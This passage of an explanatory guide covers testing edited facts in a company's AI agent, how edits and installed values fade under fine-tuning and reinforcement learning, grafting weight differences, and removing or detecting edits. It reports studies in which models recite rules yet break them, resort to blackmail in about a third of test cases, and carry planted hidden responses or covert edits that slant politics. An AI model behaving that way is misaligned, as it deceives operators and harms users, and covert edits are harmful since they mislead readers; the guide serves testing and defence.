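For Northgate's agent, the operator should run every test on the original model, on the original model with the new facts in its prompt, and on the edited model. Testing the original model matters because it may already give the wanted answer. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, the original model often favoured the false version of events after its cutoff because the true events were so surprising. Comparing the edited model with the prompted one shows whether the edit was worth making.

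Someone who has not seen the training documents should write the questions. The agent should have its normal instructions and tools and write its answers in full. An unclear answer should count as a failure. The pass marks below are suggestions for an agent whose mistakes are serious but not dangerous.

| Test | Example | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Where is Northgate's office? (in many wordings) | 100 | 95 correct |
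| Truth and negation | True-or-false statements, half of them false, and sentences with "not" | 100 | 90 correct |
| Consequences | Which public holidays close the office? | 100 | 90 correct, and at least as many as the prompted model |
| Several turns | A user insists twice, without evidence, that the office is in Chicago | 100 | Keeps to Lisbon in 90 |
| Conflicting documents | A web search returns an old directory that lists Chicago | 100 | Checks the date or reports the conflict in 90 |
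| Tool use | Book a call with the office during working hours | 300 | No call at the wrong time |
| Unrelated answers | Other companies, career advice, requests it should refuse | 300 | At most 6 worse than the original model's |
| General ability | Mathematics, general knowledge, real and invented names | Several hundred of each | Within two percentage points of the original model |

The edit should pass only if it meets every mark. An average would allow good answers to direct questions to hide wrong bookings.

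In the tool-use test, the operator should check the calendar entry rather than the agent's message, because the agent could promise 3 p.m. in Lisbon and save 3 p.m. in Chicago. The 300 tasks should differ from one another, and some should run for many steps. If the agent made mistakes in 1% of such tasks, the chance of a clean result would be only

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%.$$

The operator can test the refund rule in a copy of the payment system that holds no real money. The test cases should include refunds just below and just above $500, one refund split into two payments, customers who insist, and an email that falsely claims a manager's approval. A reasonable pass mark is no unauthorised payment in 300 attempts and at least 95% of the permitted refunds paid without delay. Testing a value such as honesty requires tasks in which the agent could gain by lying, which BehaviorBench's questions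 don't provide.

An agent that makes no errors in 300 attempts could still have an error rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 such requests a month would make almost 100 unauthorised payments, so the payment software should keep enforcing the limit even after the agent passes.

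## Keeping, moving and removing an edit

Suppose Northgate's agent passes all its tests, and a month later the company fine-tunes it on customer-service chats that never mention Lisbon. That training can still shift the weights that store the edit, so an edit that lasts from one conversation to the next may not survive fine-tuning.

### How many edited facts survive fine-tuning

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND to put between 100 and 10,000 facts into several open models. It then fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ZsRE edits that worked before and after training on the common-sense questions.

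| Model and editor | Before | After training a LoRA adapter | After training all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that full fine-tuning removes more edits than adapter training holds for Llama 2 but not for GPT-J, where nearly every edit survived full fine-tuning and adapter training removed more. The training data also affected how many edits survived. With 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, about 90% still worked after adapter training on common-sense questions, but only 76% after the same training on HotpotQA.

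Losses could also add up over several rounds of training. The adapter left about 85% of GPT-J's edits working, and if each later round removed the same share of what remained, four rounds would leave

$$0.85^4 \approx 52\%.$$

The loss looks smaller in the paper's headline figure, which is that fine-tuning undid 25.27% of AlphaEdit's successful edits in GPT-J when there were 10,000 edits. But the success rate in that test fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, a loss of much more than a quarter of the successes, so the two figures must count success differently.

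AlphaEdit's edits usually faded faster than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit writes in directions that ordinary text doesn't use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without any penalty. The formula for a gradient points the other way. For an input $x$ with no component in those directions, $Px = 0$, and therefore

$$\nabla_W P = \delta x^{\top}P = \delta (Px)^{\top} = 0.$$

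Plain gradient descent on such text would not change AlphaEdit's part of the matrix. But common optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient separately, and a LoRA adapter starts from random numbers that point partly in the unused directions. Training the earlier layers can also change the key for "Mexico", so it no longer matches the edit's key. Any of these could explain the losses, but the study didn't test them.

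### Why facts from the original training last longer

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well GPT-2 XL retained edited facts and facts from its original training. They tracked 50 edited facts and 100 original ones through four kinds of fine-tuning: on web pages, short factual statements, film review classification, and instructions with answers. To keep the comparison fair, they removed any fine-tuning text that shared a keyword with the tested facts.

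About 80% of the native facts survived every kind of fine-tuning, while most editing methods lost a larger share of their edits on at least some tasks. The native facts were less durable than this suggests, because that share had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when the researchers made the edits. A similar share survived in models they fine-tuned without editing, so fine-tuning can remove native facts too.

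An edit could be lost even when the model was highly confident in the new answer. In one example, the original model gave "Microsoft" a probability of 25.8% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After a ROME edit, the model gave "Apple" 99.2%. Training on a set of unrelated web pages cut this to 29.7% in less than half a pass, and after two passes the model's top answer was "Intel".

"Microsoft" did not return to the top three. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a model that lost the edited answer "Philadelphia" answered "London" instead of the original "Paris". An agent that loses its edit about Mexico might therefore address a letter to a third politician, and a test that checks only for López Obrador's name would miss the mistake.

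Wen and Zhang's explanation is that a model learns native facts from many different sentences and spreads them over many layers, whereas an edit relies on one wording and a few layers. The number of layers can't be the only cause, because MEMIT spread its edits over six layers and still lost more of them than ROME, which used one. However, MEMIT also installed ten facts at a time. MALMEN, a relative of MEND, kept its facts about as well as native ones in three of the four tasks. It did worse when the fine-tuning consisted of short factual statements, the only task where ROME did best.

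Measurements inside the models also fit the idea that edits are slight. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the hidden states much further than editing did, and in a nearly unrelated direction. Edits that survived had moved the hidden states further than edits that faded. Edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last longer than edits to rare ones such as "Lecanorales", an order of lichens.

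### Does it help to leave the edited layers alone?

Fine-tuning only the layers that don't contain an edit can protect it. Wen and Zhang edited one early layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, then trained only the layers after the fortieth. The edited facts survived as well as facts from the model's original training. When they trained five neighbouring layers at a time, the edits degraded most if those five included the edited layer.

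Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit on Llama 2. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, training only the unedited layers left 60.3% of the edits working, and training every layer left 90.6%. There is reason to distrust that comparison, because in the paper's main results only 49% to 57% of edits still worked with the same model, editor, data and number of edits, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. The 90.6% also matches a result for GPT-2 XL to two decimal places, as does the corresponding figure for 100 edits. If the figures for training every layer do come from GPT-2 XL, then training only the unedited layers of Llama 2 preserved slightly more edits than training every layer.

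Freezing layers is therefore still worth trying when there are only a few edits, although it slows the new training and limits what the model can learn. It can't help once most layers contain edits. Cheng and colleagues also propose penalising changes to the hidden states in the edited layers, or removing the part of each training step that would disturb the edits, but tested neither. A simpler precaution is to mix the edited facts into the new training data, since breadth-first training retains facts by returning to them.

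### Values wear off too

Values that developers install with documents are more elaborate than a single edit, but later training can weaken them too. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on chats in which an assistant gave compassionate answers. They scored both copies on 26 questions about animal welfare, then trained them on instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives the scores in per cent.

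| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on chats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The advantage of the documents had vanished after 5,000 examples. The two copies differed in more than format, since the first learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million. They tied at the end partly because the second copy improved by 11 points. Unrelated instruction training can make a model better at answering questions of any kind, and the test can't distinguish that improvement from greater compassion.

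But one effect did survive further instruction training: a model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about urban density.

The subject of the later training may matter more than the amount. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a similar model that initially scored 60.2% on the English questions. Its score fell to 35.7% after training on 5,000 general helpfulness examples, but rose to 65.2% after the same amount of training on code. They suggest that code interferes less because it has little in common with moral questions. Answer length could also explain part of the gap, because the helpfulness data contains many short answers, and a model that answers briefly will mention fewer of the considerations that earn points.

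Training an agent to write better code may therefore put an installed value at less risk than training it to chat more pleasantly. The evidence comes from only 30 questions and one small model, so it supports testing more carefully after chat training but doesn't justify skipping the tests after code training.

### Reciting the rules and breaking them

The loss is most worrying when the model's statements don't reveal it. Baines and colleagues found this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that shares the work out fairly and never mentions price. They then gave it 8,192 practice assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price were later made to conflict, the model followed the charter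 90% of the time.

They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the 8,192 practice assignments with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. But it recalled the charter's clauses as well as before, recited them when asked how it would choose a crew, and said about as often that it would put rules before profit, so an operator who tested it only by chatting with it would have missed the problem and approved it.

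The 164 examples were only 2% of the data in this stage, but they were the only ones that indicated which motive to follow, and all of them favoured profit. The documents had already described the charter at great length, and adding more hardly helped. With a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million, the rate after the 164 examples was 17%.

The effect was weaker in the opposite direction. A model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after 164 examples that favoured the charter. Most of these results come from a single training run each, but the same pattern appeared in two smaller models.

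A separate test covered rules that appear in the documents but not in the fine-tuning demonstrations. The fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the models learned those whether or not they had been trained on the documents. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time after training on the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples. In another invented setting, a version of Python, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell as fine-tuning went on.

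The refund agent could fail in the same way. Its training logs might contain a few dozen cases where a hurried employee paid more than $500 without asking a manager. Before fine-tuning an agent on real records, developers should search them for examples that break the agent's rules. They should also include separate demonstrations of each important rule.

### What survives reinforcement learning

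After document training, most developers use reinforcement learning, and the evidence on whether values survive it is mixed.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of Anthropic's constitutional documents persisted through a round of training that also rewarded harmlessness. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that rewarding generally helpful answers did not reduce compassion, while supervised training did. But when Seawell and colleagues trained for helpfulness with the same family of reward model, their model scored 15.4% on their full multilingual question set, compared with 30.3% after training that rewarded good code. Both scores are well below the roughly 44% that their results for the starting model imply. Brazilek and Tidmarsh worked on both studies, but neither paper explains the difference.

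Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the assignments where following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew. Without written reasoning, the model trained on the charter ended up only 8 percentage points more likely to follow it than a model that had never read about it. When they let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

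The largest test used another team's two versions of NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron Super, only one of which had trained on constitutional documents. Before chat training, the version trained on the documents resorted to blackmail in 0% of test cases and the other in 19%. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested both after chat training and found rates of 31.5% with the documents and 37% without. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%. The documents still made a difference at the end, but a model that resorts to blackmail in about a third of test cases has not usefully kept the value.

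Reinforcement learning probably preserves a value when the rewards favour it. Otherwise, the value may or may not survive, so an operator can't predict the result from the training method alone.

### Moving an edit by adding a difference

If training wears an edit away, an operator can put the edit back afterwards. Nutter and colleagues do this by grafting. They take the base model, as it was before chat training, and train it on the documents. Subtracting the original base weights from the result gives a difference, which they add to the finished chat model:

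$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{base, trained on documents}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, normally 1. If a weight is 2.0 in the base model, the documents move it to 2.3, and chat training separately moves it to 1.5, the grafted value is $1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8$. In real midtraining, chat training would start from 2.3 and might end at a different value. A graft therefore only approximates midtraining, but it avoids repeating the chat training.

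Grafting also does less damage than directly training the chat model on the documents. The table compares the two methods on Qwen3-14B for five false claims, with scores out of 100. To make the comparison fair, Nutter and colleagues used a version of the directly trained model that believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted one.

| Measure | Unedited model | Documents on the chat model | Graft |
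|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false claims | 9.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| General ability and tool use | 78.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Telling real things from invented ones | 87.3 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

The third row measures how much the model treats other invented things as real, a fault that Sutradhar and Roger found in models trained on false documents about the invented mineral orrenite. The fourth measures how firmly the model prefers one thing to another when it has to choose one from each pair.

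Grafting worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B. It preserved the model's other beliefs, but the model showed the trained behaviour much less than after direct training. It scored 42.5 with grafting, 74.6 with direct training and 27.2 with no training. Some of the reduced damage may come from the edit being weaker. Grafting did work on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, where it avoided about 61% of the loss in decisiveness and 37% of the confusion about invented things.

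With the Nemotron models, Nutter and colleagues took the change in weights that came from training on constitutional documents before chat training, and added it to finished models that had not been trained on those documents. The blackmail rate fell to 1.2% in the chat-trained model and 0.2% in the model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The rates were this low because the researchers added the change last, so no later training weakened it. They did not train the edited models further, so there is no evidence that the change would survive later training better than ordinary midtraining does. This method is a good way to restore a value if the operator repeats it after every round of training.

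### What makes a graft work

The weight difference can only be added to a model whose matrices have the same shape, and in practice the two models also need a shared training history. *Graft organisms*, a collection of adapters on Hugging Face, tested this on the seven-billion-weight version of OLMo-3, whose developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training. An adapter trained on a checkpoint from the main pretraining run had essentially no effect on the finished chat model, but one trained on a checkpoint from after the first round of chat training worked as well as one trained directly on the finished model. Adapters from checkpoints closer to the finished model tended to transfer better, though each adapter comes from a single run.

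Training an adapter on the closest checkpoint has side effects, though, so the last checkpoint before chat training seems the best compromise. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters at several stages of the larger OLMo-3 32B. Only the one from before chat training preserved the model's preferences and its sense of what is real, and it did so on every later checkpoint they tried. It had a weaker effect on behaviour, scoring 42.4 against 57.0 for direct training on the final Instruct model. An operator can use the earlier checkpoint only if the developer has published it.

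The format of the training data also matters. Adapters trained on documents transferred at normal strength, but those trained on chats did not. In one experiment, the researchers trained an adapter on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. The graft had almost no such effect at a strength of 1, and matched direct training only at a strength of 3. An operator who grafts an adapter trained on chats should test several strengths.

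Weight differences can also transfer between model releases. *GIFT* (2026) describes earlier work that transferred them from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 to reproduce abilities without new training. In *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), differences computed on one chat variant of Qwen3-4B also worked on other variants. Both results concern general skills, so they are only indirect evidence about facts and values. For direct edits, it is simpler to keep the list of facts and run the editor again on the new model, which takes minutes and uses that model's own keys.

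### Taking an edit out

The surest way to remove an edit is to restore a copy of the weights from before it. An operator who kept the edit in a separate adapter can unload it. If the edit was merged into the weights and nothing has changed since, subtracting the saved difference restores the original weights, apart from rounding errors. After further training, subtraction removes the original change but leaves any adjustments the training made in response to it. A later edit may also depend on an earlier one, because the software calculated it on a model that already contained the earlier edit.

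Fine-tuning often weakens an edit, but it is a poor way to remove one. It leaves some edits in place and replaces others with an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one. *Position* also cites a method for planting hidden responses. Its developers found that the responses survived fine-tuning.

Someone who receives a model without its history has to find out whether it contains edits. If the original is public, comparing the two files shows which matrices differ. A single ROME edit would appear as a rank-one change to one matrix, but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards would hide it. For cases where the original isn't available, researchers have trained simple classifiers to recognise edited facts from the model's hidden states and output probabilities. According to *Position*, these work well on direct edits and less well on those from MALMEN, especially for facts unlike the ones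 in the classifier's training. They also need a list of facts to check, which a worried user doesn't have.

Methods for reversing edits were less advanced when *Position* appeared in early 2025. The method it describes trains special tokens to restore the original answer, and it undoes only edits made through the prompt. The same group has since published *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2026), which may have narrowed this gap.

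### Undisclosed edits in shared models

Anyone can download an open model, change it and upload the result under a similar name. *Position* describes a hypothetical model that its publisher advertises as better at summarising news. Even if that is true, the model could contain edits that slant its politics or make it state falsehoods about particular people. Ordinary benchmarks would probably miss a handful of such edits. A user who noticed a false answer would take it for a normal mistake, and a journalist who missed it might pass it on to thousands of readers.

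One objection is that editing damages models too much to be useful for this. According to the paper, researchers have fixed many of the faults, but its assessment of editing is somewhat too favorable because it relies on the kind of scores that fall sharply when a model has to write freely. Still, an attacker doesn't need thousands of precise edits, and a few can leave general ability almost untouched. Another objection is that most people use closed models. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an employee with access to the weights could edit those models too.

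*Position* proposes three safeguards. Hosting sites could verify that a published model came from the training its publisher describes. Developers could try to build models that lose their general abilities if someone edits them without a private key, though the paper admits this would be hard. Sites could also award a badge to publishers who declare their edits. A badge would help honest publishers keep records, but a dishonest one could declare only the harmless edits. Verification would do the most to stop deliberate deception, though repeating a training run can be expensive. Until verification exists, a company should download models from the original developer and check that the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, matches the published one.

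### A maintenance routine

An edit needs a record from the day it is made. The adapters in *Graft organisms* are a good example, since each comes with its training settings, a hash of its weights and the exact version of the base model it requires. An adapter loaded onto a different version doesn't behave as described. Northgate's log might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | The office is in Lisbon (previously Chicago) |
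| Reason and approval | The company moved; the operations manager approved the edit |
| Starting model | Exact version and hash, with a stored copy |
| Method | Training documents, settings and software version |
| Edit file | The adapter or weight difference, kept separately even if merged |
| Test results | Scores for the original, prompted and edited models |
| Review date | Three months before the Lisbon lease ends |

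The operator should repeat the full set of tests after every training run, merged adapter or new edit, however unrelated it seems. The agent should have to book calls and process refunds in a test system, not just answer questions about Lisbon, because the clerk in the charter experiment could still recite rules it no longer followed. Testers should record each answer as well as whether it was right, since a faded edit may produce an unexpected one. They should also compare the results with those from the day of the edit, not just with the previous month's.

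If the edit has weakened, the operator can reapply it to the newly trained model. This requires running the editor again for a list of facts, or reloading the adapter or adding the saved weight difference for a belief or value trained from documents. In the second case, the operator should then check that the new training still works. Where possible, edits should come after all other training in an update. If the same edit keeps fading, the operator should add examples of it to the regular training data or move it to the prompt.

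If the agent starts making serious mistakes, the operator should restore the last version that passed its tests and put the correct fact or rule in the system prompt until a new edit passes. Someone also has to review what the agent has done since it last passed. At Northgate, that means checking the calendar for calls booked on Chicago time and the accounts for refunds that no manager approved.
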